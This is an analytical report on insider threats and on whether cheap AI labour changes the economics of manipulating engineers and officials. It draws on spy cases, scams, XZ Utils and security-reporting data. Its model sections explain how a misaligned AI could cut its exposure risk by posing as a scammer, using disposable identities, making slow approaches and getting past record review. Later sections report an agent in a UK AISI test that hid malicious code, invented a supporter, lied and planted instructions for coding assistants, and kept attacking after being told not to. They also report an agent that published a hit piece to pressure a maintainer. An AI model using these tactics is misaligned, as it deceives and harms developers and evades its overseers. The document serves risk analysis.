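Attackers have used similar methods against governments. In May 2025, the FBI warned that people posing as senior American officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials and their contacts. The senders tried to build rapport, then sent a link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging service. An attacker who gained access to one official's account could then use it to approach people who trusted that official.

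That summer, somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable that American news organisations obtained, the impostor used the encrypted messaging service Signal to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

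This is a rare case in which the public knows roughly how many people were approached and how they responded. Five refusals are still a very small sample. If 40% of such officials would have complied, there would still be about an 8% chance of all five refusing. The attempt also relied on a voice that the targets could check by calling Rubio's office, and a foreign minister or governor who heard from him unexpectedly had good reason to call.

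Other campaigns have worked without a convincing imitation of a specific person. In February 2026, Germany's domestic intelligence and cybersecurity agencies warned that attackers were contacting politicians, military officers, diplomats and journalists on Signal. Some attackers posed as Signal's support staff and asked for a security code, while others persuaded the target to scan a QR code that linked the attacker's device to the target's account. In March, the Dutch intelligence services attributed a similar campaign to Russia and said that Dutch government employees were among the victims.

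The users themselves let the attackers in, and Signal's encryption remained intact. An experienced diplomat may be very good at noticing when a foreign counterpart is evasive but not know how a messaging service contacts its customers. The published warnings do not give enough information to calculate what share of the targeted officials fell for these messages, so it is unclear whether officials did so more or less often than other users would have.

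### Professionals caught by familiar scams

Some professionals have fallen for methods that criminals usually use on the public. David Slater, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, worked as a civilian Air Force employee at US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces. He held a Top Secret clearance and attended classified briefings on Russia's war in Ukraine. According to the Department of Justice, he passed information about military targets and Russian capabilities to someone on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine. In July 2025, he pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose national defence information.

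Slater's correspondent made little effort to hide what she wanted. Her messages, as quoted in the indictment, asked about secret plans and called him her "secret informant love". Bishop, the contractor in Hawaii, knew his girlfriend in person, but Slater gave secrets to someone he had met online. As an officer with decades of service, he must have known that giving her secrets was forbidden, even though he seems to have been deceived about the relationship.

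Shan Hanes ran Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas. Between May and July 2023, he sent $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency scam, and the bank collapsed. He had already put in his own savings and money he stole from his church and an investment club. In August 2024, a federal judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison.

Hanes was both a victim and an embezzler. Like other victims of fake investment accounts, he apparently believed that one more payment would release his profits, but he knew the money was not his. His authority made the loss far larger, because his employees made the transfers on his instructions and the scammers did not have to deceive them. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that staff had bypassed the bank's own limits, and partly attributed this to Hanes's dominant position.

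Pradeep Kurulkar directed a laboratory in Pune for India's defence research organisation. The police arrested him in May 2023 and accused him of sharing secrets with a Pakistani agent who used the name Zara Dasgupta and posed as a software engineer in Britain. According to Indian newspaper reports on the charge sheet, he discussed missiles and other weapons with her while pursuing what he thought was a romance. He reportedly told her that one missile report was too sensitive to send, but that he could show it to her in person. The charge sheet gives only the prosecution's side, but if it is accurate, Kurulkar remembered his security training well enough not to send the report and still talked to her about it.

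In January 2012, Paul Frampton, a theoretical physicist at the University of North Carolina, flew to Bolivia to meet a bikini model with whom he believed he was in an online relationship. She was not there, but a man gave him a suitcase to take to her. A friend warned him that it would contain cocaine. Police in Buenos Aires found two kilograms in it, and an Argentine court later convicted him of smuggling. Prosecutors pointed to text messages in which he appeared to refer to the drugs, but Frampton said that the messages were jokes and that he had been tricked. Maxine Swann told his story in the New York Times Magazine in 2013.

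The court's verdict leaves some doubt about how far Frampton was deceived, but he had no obvious reason to cross a continent except to meet the woman. His work in physics gave him no practice in judging strangers on a dating site. It may have made him too confident in his own reasoning, although one case cannot establish that.

All four men had years of professional experience, and three of them had authority or secrets that an outsider would want. Their cases show that such people can fall for crude approaches, but not how often they do, because people rarely report failed approaches, such as a flirtatious message that a scientist ignored.

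Hanes's case is also hard to reconcile with the claim that expertise protects people in their own field. He knew about lending and bank controls, yet he believed in an investment that a cautious banker would have questioned. Cryptocurrency was arguably outside his speciality, but the claim cannot be tested if every failure is counted as outside the person's field.

### The volunteer who shared control

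XZ Utils is a set of free programs that compress data, and many computers running the Linux operating system include it. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, unpaid and mostly alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements, which he accepted.

In the spring of 2022, other accounts started to complain on the project's public mailing list that Collin was working too slowly. One wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin answered in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded his critics that the project was an unpaid hobby. He added that Jia Tan might take a larger role in future. The accounts that complained had almost no other history online, so security researchers suspect they belonged to the same attackers.

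Jia Tan was publishing new versions by March 2023. In February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attackers run commands on other people's computers.

Collin was tired and had more work than he could manage, and a competent person offered to help. Unlike the spies in the previous section, he did not need money or want revenge. Most exhausted maintainers would be right to accept such an offer, and nobody asked Collin to do anything he recognised as harmful. The attackers also created some of the pressure themselves, so they did not have to wait for a crisis. They spent months earning his trust, whereas Saayman, the axios maintainer, gave his attackers access in a single meeting.

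Another expert stopped the attack. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test computer took about half a second longer than it should have. He investigated, found the backdoor and published a warning before the malicious versions had reached most Linux users. Very few people would have noticed the delay and been able to trace its cause.

### Where expertise helps

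Collin was an expert in compression software, but he had to decide whether to trust a helpful stranger, which programmers are not specially trained to do. Freund, by contrast, had a technical fault to investigate. *An Overview of Phishing Victimization* (2022) describes earlier research that fits this distinction. Security experts and other people both try to understand why they received an email, but experts look for details that do not fit, which can lead them to suspect phishing. Non-experts are more likely to go on to do what the email asks.

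To detect a deception, an expert still has to notice something odd. The university trial's emails came from internal addresses, as they would if an attacker had taken over a colleague's account. Of the 34 employees who answered a questionnaire after entering data, all but one said they had checked the message in some way. Common checks included the sender's address, which looked genuine. Only 34 of 463 people replied, and some may have been embarrassed to admit that they had not checked. Even so, careful people can be deceived when the signs they have learned to check all look normal.

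Knowing about a threat also doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise it. Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018), in *Phishing in an Academic Community*, found that students who had cybersecurity training or belonged to cybersecurity clubs were less susceptible to phishing emails. But students who said they understood phishing were more susceptible than those who had never heard of it. The study was observational, and students who had just fallen for a phishing email may have answered the survey differently. Still, it gives some reason to trust practice more than a person's own claim to be well informed.

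Expertise probably protects people when an approach contains a flaw that their work has taught them to notice. A software engineer is more likely to spot a malicious code change than a member of the public, who could not read it. There is no good evidence that the same engineer would be better than other people at judging a romance, a job offer or a friendly colleague's request for more access. An attacker who knows what a target is good at can choose an approach that relies on trust instead of that skill.

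## What makes insiders harder to approach, and does cheap AI labour change that?

An attacker who has chosen the right approach to an engineer or official may still fail, because governments and many employers give their insiders protections that private citizens don't have. The widow in Mesa, for example, had only a bank that tried to dissuade her. Governments and these employers investigate people before granting access, keep checking them afterwards and require them to report suspicious contacts. Colleagues may also notice something odd, and some acts need a second person's approval.

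AI systems could approach insiders far more cheaply than human recruiters can. How much this would help an attacker depends on the protections around insiders, especially on whether people who refuse an approach report it.

### Background checks and polygraphs

Before granting a clearance, American investigators look into a person's finances, foreign ties, drug use, criminal record and other matters that might make them unreliable. This probably keeps out some people a recruiter could easily have exploited. But investigators can only find problems that already exist. None of the 30 imprisoned spies in the Project Slammer interviews had taken a trusted job in order to spy, so they would have passed even a perfect check of their intentions. An honest person who is later tricked would also pass.

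Some agencies add a polygraph, which records changes in breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The Congressional Research Service (2007), citing a National Research Council review, says polygraphs can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection.

CIA officer Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while spying for Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*. He explained his lavish spending by saying his wife's family was rich, and for some time nobody seems to have checked. A Senate report found that he had passed the polygraphs even though some of his responses appeared deceptive (Los Angeles Times, 1994). When the CIA and the FBI began a joint investigation in 1991, Ames topped a list of 29 employees under scrutiny, but investigators did not ask for his financial records for ten months.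 Larry Wu-Tai Chin, an intelligence analyst who spied for China for decades, also passed a polygraph at first (Salon, 1999).

The polygraph may have worked better on Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer who spied for Russia. In an internet forum post titled *What's more effective than the polygraph?*, Barland quotes the FBI's affidavit in the case. A CIA examiner noticed Nicholson taking deep breaths during the control questions, apparently to manipulate the result. The FBI then reviewed his travel and bank records and found unexplained deposits after foreign trips. Barland infers that the polygraph gave the first sign of Nicholson's spying, though a forum post is weak evidence.

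Even a much better test would flag mostly loyal employees, because spies are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 employees include ten spies, and that a test flags 80% of spies and 5% of everyone else. It would flag eight spies and about 5,000 loyal employees. The agency could not dismiss them all, and thoroughly investigating each would take a lot of work. Herley's scammers have the same problem when viable targets are rare.

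### Checks that continue after hiring

The US government periodically reinvestigates people with security clearances and has begun to use automated alerts about arrests and court orders. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) tested whether serious events are reported to the officials who review clearances. They checked whether events the Defense Department had already recorded somewhere, such as positive drug tests and criminal investigations, had matching reports in its personnel security system.

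Between 65% and 99% of events were missing a corresponding security report, depending on the type of event and how the researchers matched the records. The share was 91% to 98% for positive drug tests, 66% to 73% for criminal investigations, and 86% to 93% even for arrests that the automated alerts had picked up.

These events had little to do with foreign recruiters, and a commander may have dealt with some of them informally. But they were serious, and the department had already recorded them. If such records often fail to reach the people who decide on clearances, a vague suspicion about an employee's new friend seems even less likely to.

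Checks can also come too late. Montes, the defence analyst who spied for Cuba, came under suspicion in 1994, but investigators could not prove anything and she kept passing secrets for years, according to The Washington Times (2003). Herbig reports that, of the known American spies who began in 1990 or later, the authorities stopped about a quarter before they could pass anything on, while the rest succeeded at least once. Catching a spy after several years still limits the damage, but catching an insider late would do much less good if an AI had needed them to approve only a single change.

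### Colleagues who notice

Coworkers may see what an investigator misses. One of Jonathan Pollard's colleagues in American naval intelligence saw him carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building on a Friday afternoon and get into a car with his wife. The colleague reported it, and investigators found that Pollard had been removing large quantities of documents for Israel. His supervisor already thought he was a poor employee but had not suspected a security problem.

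*Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) compares this with the case of Jerry Whitworth, a member of the Walker spy ring. His Navy colleagues saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission, saw classified papers in his locker, and knew that he took such material home. They assumed he was trying to keep up with his work, and none of them reported him before his arrest.

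Whitworth's colleagues seem to have been more typical. Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security and management staff at 20 federal agencies and held discussions with supervisors and employees. Everyone agreed that people very rarely reported a colleague. Wood and Marshall-Mies also describe a review of 4,721 reinvestigations, in which colleagues gave relevant information in only 1% to 3% of the cases where they were interviewed. Former spouses did so in 16% to 29%, though investigators seldom interviewed them.

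Many employees did not want to inform on a colleague over drinking, debt or an affair, because they could not see what it had to do with national security. Others feared consequences for their colleague or for themselves. Those fears may have been justified, since in a 1992 survey of federal employees, two-fifths of those who had reported fraud, waste or other wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation or been threatened with it.

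People were more willing to report serious offences. Of the survey's 13,432 respondents, 281 had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit, and 35% of those said they reported it. Only 23 had seen someone take a bribe or kickback, but 78% of them said they reported it. This is a very small group describing its own good conduct, so the true figure could be considerably lower. Still, the pattern fits what employees told Wood and Marshall-Mies, who recommended a short list of behaviours that everyone must report. Their research centre later produced one, according to ODNI's *Personnel Security*.

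The psychologist Theodore Sarbin doubted that clearer rules would overcome the moral objection to informing on a workmate. That objection would matter less if the employee were reporting a stranger who offered money, or an AI system. But shame or fear of being fired might still keep the employee quiet.

### Reporting suspicious contacts

American clearance holders must report anyone who seeks unauthorised access to classified information, and contractors that do classified work have similar duties. These contractors sent the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency nearly 24,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal year 2021, according to HSToday, and more than 26,000 in 2022, according to GovConExec. These totals are good evidence that their staff report some approaches.

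The report totals are much weaker evidence of what share of suspicious contacts people report. 26,000 reports could mean 26,000 contacts if people reported every one, or 260,000 if they reported one in ten. The totals are also hard to compare over time. The agency's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* gives only 6,026 reports from about 13,000 contractor facilities in fiscal year 2018, but that figure includes only reports the agency had assessed as suspicious.

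The agency receives about 30,000 reports a year and finds 4,000 or 5,000 of them credible, according to an official quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*. An employee may therefore report an approach correctly without anybody tracing who was behind it. Contractors also don't always follow the rules. In fiscal year 2025 the agency documented more than 800 security violations associated with their facilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

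### The Tesla employee who reported a bribe

In July 2020, a 27-year-old Russian named Egor Kriuchkov messaged someone he had known in 2016 who worked for an American company in Nevada. The FBI's complaint, *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020), does not name the company, but *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (Associated Press, 2021) identifies it as Tesla.

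Kriuchkov flew to the United States, drove the employee and two other people to Lake Tahoe and paid for their outings. At a bar on August 3, he put his own phone and the employee's aside and said he worked for a group that would pay the employee $500,000 to install malicious software on Tesla's network. The group would flood the network with traffic to distract the security staff, copy the company's data and threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid a ransom.

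The employee told Tesla's security office, which informed the FBI. By August 7, agents were watching and recording the meetings. That day the employee asked for $1 million and an advance of $50,000. Kriuchkov later said that the group had agreed to the $1 million and cut his own share to $250,000, but the advance never arrived. Agents arrested him in Los Angeles on August 22 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020), and he pleaded guilty the following March.

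The FBI attributed the employee's cooperation to patriotism and a sense of obligation to the company. As far as the complaint shows, he had not gone through a clearance process. His report ended the plot, even though he was friends with Kriuchkov and the attackers had offered him far more than most American spies ever earned.

Other employees may have accepted similar offers. Kriuchkov claimed that his group had used insiders at several companies, and that one of them still worked for the company it had attacked three and a half years later. He was trying to reassure a nervous recruit, so he could have invented this.

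Exposure also hurt Kriuchkov much more than it hurt his partners. He went to jail, while they stayed abroad, and the complaint identifies most of them only by a first name or nickname. They lost a recruiter and whatever they had spent on his trip. An attacker who can send someone else to approach an employee has less to fear if the employee reports it.

### Acts that need two people

An organisation can also require two people for a sensitive action, so that corrupting or deceiving one of them is not enough. The US military applies this rule to nuclear weapons. Many software companies require a second programmer to approve a change before it takes effect. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a maintainer's review kept the AI agent's malicious code out. By contrast, the credentials of one maintainer, Saayman, were enough to release the malicious version of axios.

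Suppose two people each have a 5% chance of approving a harmful change. If they decide independently, the chance that both approve it is 0.25%. The attacker also has to approach two people, either of whom might report the attempt.

The benefit is much smaller when one person relies on the other. If the second approves 60% of whatever the first has approved, the chance that both approve rises to 3%. Something like this happened when employees at Heartland Tri-State Bank deferred to Hanes. Two reviewers may also make the same mistake because they have the same information. If an AI system wrote both a software change and the summary the reviewers read, one false sentence in the summary could persuade them both.

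A two-person rule therefore works best when each person checks the original evidence and can refuse without annoying a superior. It also works better against an insider who knowingly breaks a rule than against a deception that looks routine to everyone, because the insider has to find an accomplice.

### What reporting does to the economics of an approach

In the model of how scammers choose victims, a failed attempt costs only the labour wasted on it. To include reporting, let *r* be the probability that someone reports a failed approach, and *X* what this exposure costs the attacker. The average cost of a failure is then *C* + *rX*, where *C* is still the labour. With *G* still the gain from a viable target, the break-even density rises from *C*/(*G* + *C*) to

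(*C* + *rX*)/(*G* + *C* + *rX*)

For a single insider, this is the probability of compliance above which an approach is worth making.

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth $1 million, exposure costs the same amount, and people report one failed approach in five. The expected cost of exposure is then $200,000 per failure. If the labour costs $10,000, the break-even density is about 17.4%. Cheap AI labour might cut that $10,000 to $100, but the break-even density would fall only to about 16.7%.

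In the ordinary scam from the earlier section, a viable target was worth $2,000 and a wasted pursuit cost $20, with no cost included for reports. Cutting the labour cost from $20 to $0.20 lowers the break-even density from about 1% to 0.01%. The same hundredfold saving therefore makes far more scams profitable but barely changes which insiders are worth approaching.

This result depends on the assumption that exposure is expensive. The next table keeps the value of success at $1 million and varies the expected cost of exposure.

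| Expected cost of exposure per failure (*rX*) | Break-even density with $10,000 of labour | Break-even density with $100 of labour |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 17.4% | 16.7% |
| $20,000 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| $2,000 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| $0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

Cheap labour makes a large difference only when labour was a large part of the cost of approaching someone. If an attacker loses nothing by being exposed, an insider worth $1 million is like any other scam victim, and an attacker with cheap labour can afford to approach almost anybody.

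The model assumes that an attacker can absorb the loss from exposure and try again after each failure. An AI that loses its access after one report cannot try again, so its *X* would have to include the value of every later opportunity, which would raise the threshold for the first approach. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon would have fewer opportunities to lose.

### When exposure would cost an AI little

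Reporting an approach harms a misaligned AI only if somebody connects the approach to that AI. An engineer who receives a fake job offer or a request for a password will probably assume it came from a criminal. The company might block the sender and warn its staff without suspecting an AI system. With tens of thousands of suspicious contacts in a year, investigators could not trace them all.

Suppose people still report one failed approach in five, but only one report in 100 leads back to the AI. The expected cost of exposure falls from $200,000 to $2,000 per failed approach. Cheap labour would then lower the break-even density from about 1.2% to 0.2%, close to its effect in an ordinary scam. Imitating a scammer could therefore make approaches to insiders far less risky, but it would limit the AI to the sort of messages insiders have learned to expect from scammers.

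Disposable identities have a similar effect. The spies on LinkedIn could abandon a fake profile once a target became suspicious, and an AI could do the same with an invented recruiter or customer. But a new identity has no reputation. The attackers in the XZ Utils case spent more than two years building one for Jia Tan, and lost it when the identity was exposed. Persuasive identities are often hard to replace, so an attacker may have to choose between an identity that people trust and one that is safe to abandon.

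Cheap labour could weaken this constraint, because an AI could maintain many such identities for years and carry on after losing some of them. It could also spread an approach over many harmless steps. A supposed colleague might discuss technical questions with an engineer for months before making an improper request, and an engineer who lost interest before then would have nothing to report. If only a tenth of the people who would refuse the improper request ever heard it, the expected cost of exposure in the example would fall from $200,000 to $20,000. With cheap labour, the break-even density would then be about 2%, compared with 17.4% for a direct approach that used $10,000 of labour.

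Cheap AI labour could also be used to study people before contacting them. A human recruiter would need months to read everything that 500 engineers have published. If this research reliably identified five people who each had a 30% chance of complying, all five would be above even the 17.4% threshold. The research might not be reliable, though, because hardly anybody has data on insiders who gave in.

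These possibilities weaken the claim that reporting protects insiders from cheap AI labour. The claim is strongest when someone investigators can identify makes an explicit offer, as Kriuchkov did. It is much weaker when the approach is anonymous and looks like ordinary crime, or when nothing improper happens until late in a long acquaintance.

### AI systems as daily colleagues

Scammers and most recruiters have to reach an insider from outside, but AI systems already work beside engineers every day. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development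 work, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the research figure.

Writing a large share of the code doesn't mean making a large share of the decisions, and Anthropic describes the research that Claude leads as work under human supervision. But the figures suggest that people at one leading developer constantly receive requests and proposals from an AI system. Such a system would need almost no additional labour to approach an engineer, since talking with engineers is already part of its job.

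Daily contact may also raise trust. An engineer who has approved hundreds of good changes from the same system has a reason to check the next one less carefully. Collin came to trust Jia Tan in much this way, after many useful contributions. People also tend to explain away odd behaviour from someone they work with, as Whitworth's colleagues did. If a helpful AI system asked for a permission it did not need, an engineer might assume it had misunderstood the task. The strength of this effect is hard to predict, because an engineer who has seen the system make many mistakes may instead become more careful.

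The company's own AI system would have a lot to lose, unlike a stranger with a disposable identity, and its conversations take place on systems the company controls. Kriuchkov told the Tesla employee to delete their messages, and the FBI needed the employee's help to record him. An AI developer can keep a record of every request its system makes and who approved it, without asking the engineer to report anything.

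Such records could make exposure much more likely. Suppose engineers report one failed approach in five, and a review of the records catches half of the rest. The chance of exposure then rises from 20% to 60%, and the break-even density in the earlier example rises from about 17% to 37.5%, even if the labour is almost free. Records might also expose successful approaches in time to reverse them, which would reduce what the AI gains.

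But somebody has to read the records. The Defense Department already had a record of each event that Dickerhoof and colleagues examined, and most never reached its security system. An AI system that writes most of a company's code also produces far more text than the company's staff can read, so the company may need a second AI system to search it. The protection then depends partly on whether the second system is trustworthy and whether the first can alter its own records.

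A failed approach may also be hard to recognise. Engineers often reject an AI system's suggestions because they are wrong or unnecessary, so an engineer who turned down a proposal to relax a security check would have no reason to tell anyone. The system could make the same proposal to another engineer the next day. Each engineer would have seen only one bad suggestion, so the company would have to compare requests across its staff to notice the pattern.

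## What has happened when AI systems tried to influence people?

In July 2026, an AI agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real software project. It was taking part in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Cases like this are rare, so most of the evidence on AI manipulation comes from experiments, usually on people without special access.

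### The agent that invented a supporter

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models had to break into simulated company networks. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected users, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

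Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's long effort, so they were not independent attempts. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions, so the counts are a poor basis for comparing them.

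Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, describes how the most serious run began. After failing to solve the exercise by the permitted methods, the agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for software that the machine might download and chose a project whose developers had no connection with the test. It planned to get malicious code into the project and wait for the machine to install it. The machine would not have installed the code, so the agent was trying to manipulate people whose access was useless to it.

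The agent offered the project a working bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, had been looking for projects to contribute to because he wanted to improve his job prospects. He noticed the hidden code and posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation and altered the code. It then used another account it had created to pose as a user who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong.

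The agent also sent five messages under invented names to the project's maintainer and another developer. Two messages carried harmful files, and three tried to persuade a developer to accept the code. The agent hid instructions where the developers' AI coding assistants might read them, which could have removed the need for a person to agree.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir began to doubt his conclusion when both accounts disagreed with him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer agreed and rejected the change. Demir told Reuters, in an interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that he had thought the agent was human "because it was clearly lying to me".

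Demir could settle the dispute by testing the code, much as Freund could investigate a delay in the XZ Utils case. If the two accounts had been vouching for a person's character, Demir would have had nothing comparable to test. The dispute was also public, so a stranger with no role in the project could step in. A private conversation between an AI system and one engineer would not have this protection.

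None of the approaches worked, but only two developers received them. If each developer had a 50% chance of complying, both would still refuse a quarter of the time. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

The agent carried on after Demir's warning and considered starting again under a new identity, so public exposure did little to deter it. AISI's security staff stopped it by ending all the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic leaving the test system.

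### What the test conditions allowed

AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The public cannot buy the models in this configuration, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

The instructions did not forbid contact with outsiders either. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. This may have pushed it towards more extreme methods, but it doesn't fully explain its behaviour, because agents acted similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed.

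Because of these conditions, one run in five is not a reliable forecast for ordinary use. The incident is still fairly good evidence that an AI system can come up with this kind of manipulation by itself. The agent researched the maintainers, invented a supporter and kept up its story when challenged, all to complete a task that did not mention persuasion.

### Did the agent treat the people as real?

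The agent's written reasoning was inconsistent about what was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent considered it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, and it called them "personas".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked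 it about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

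Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely cause is a strong tendency to complete assigned tasks. However, they had no access to the details of the model's training, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

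Whether the agent believed the people it targeted were real matters a great deal for judging the model. Constantin reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", but an agent that attacks people it has wrongly classed as fictional is different from one that knowingly harms them. The difference matters much less to the people contacted, because Demir and the maintainer read the same messages whatever the agent had concluded about them.

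False reasoning could also mislead anyone who checks an AI system's records. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic in which Mythos 5's invalid reasoning would probably have kept one of the company's monitors from raising an alarm. In the AISI case, Anthropic believes its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

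To find out how widespread the behaviour was, the AISI researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 0% to 8%. The figures for newer Anthropic models may be low partly because the models recognised that their behaviour was being tested. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

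These replays and simulations measure how often models attempt such an attack. None had a real person as the target, so they don't show how many maintainers would have given in.

### The matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent put pressure on a maintainer of a real software project, not in a test. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

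Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent attacked his reputation to pressure him because he decides what code goes into widely used software. He did not change his decision, and the agent later published an apology. There was no sign that the agent's code was malicious.

The person running the agent later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to write the attack. Outsiders cannot easily check this, so it is unclear how much of the idea came from the AI system.

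The post seems to have influenced bystanders more than its target. Shambaugh informally estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, especially where people had read its post but not his. If an agent attacked an insider this way, colleagues who believed the attack might be harder to ignore than the attack itself.

Shambaugh could cite a clear rule, and the agent was openly an AI. The choice would have been harder for a maintainer who, like Collin, had to decide whether an apparently human contributor deserved more trust.

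### AI-run romance and AI-written phishing

The incidents involve too few people to give a success rate, so any estimate has to come from experiments. Gressel and colleagues' romance-scam trial, described earlier, came closest to a long manipulative relationship. Its volunteers complied with the language model far more often than with the human operator and reported trusting it more. If each volunteer received one request from each partner, about ten complied with the model and about four with the human.

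The trial had only 22 volunteers, too few to show whether lonely or less educated people complied more often. The researchers also ran romance-scam conversations through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. This is not very surprising, because most messages in a romance scam are friendly and harmless when read one at a time.

Loneliness has received more attention in research on ordinary chatbot use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use might increase loneliness, or lonely people might use chatbots more. The finding could also mean that lonely people would be easier for an AI to manipulate, but nobody in the trial was asked to act against their interests.

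Phishing trials measure compliance more directly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues had an AI system search for public information about 101 volunteers and write each of them a tailored email. Of those who received one, 54% clicked on its link. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The AI system gathered accurate and useful information on 88% of the volunteers.

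*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), by a similar group of researchers, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them, about a fifth of the rate in the 2024 study. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 2024 emails drew on research about each recipient, while the 2025 emails addressed older people in general. The 11% is close to the average click rate among the hospital employees discussed earlier, most of whom were of working age and had received security training.

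The comparison suggests that good preparation can matter more than the target's age. This is a concern for insiders, because engineers and officials often have a long public record of papers, talks and code. But all of these volunteers had agreed to take part in research, and opening a link is a small step that breaks no rule.

### Experts who lost to an AI at persuasion

In political and charitable persuasion, people know what they are being asked to give. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

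The experts were competing with the AI to persuade members of the public, so this is not evidence that AI can persuade experts. The donation result is still useful because people often agree with an argument without acting on it, and these people gave away money. However, a donor does not have to deceive an employer or risk prison, and may feel good about the gift afterwards.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested how persuasive 19 language models were in conversations with nearly 77,000 adults in Britain about 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and evidence. The methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

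This might work less well on an engineer who can check a claim about their own system. It could work better on the same engineer in a discussion of regulation or company strategy, where checking 20 claims would take hours.

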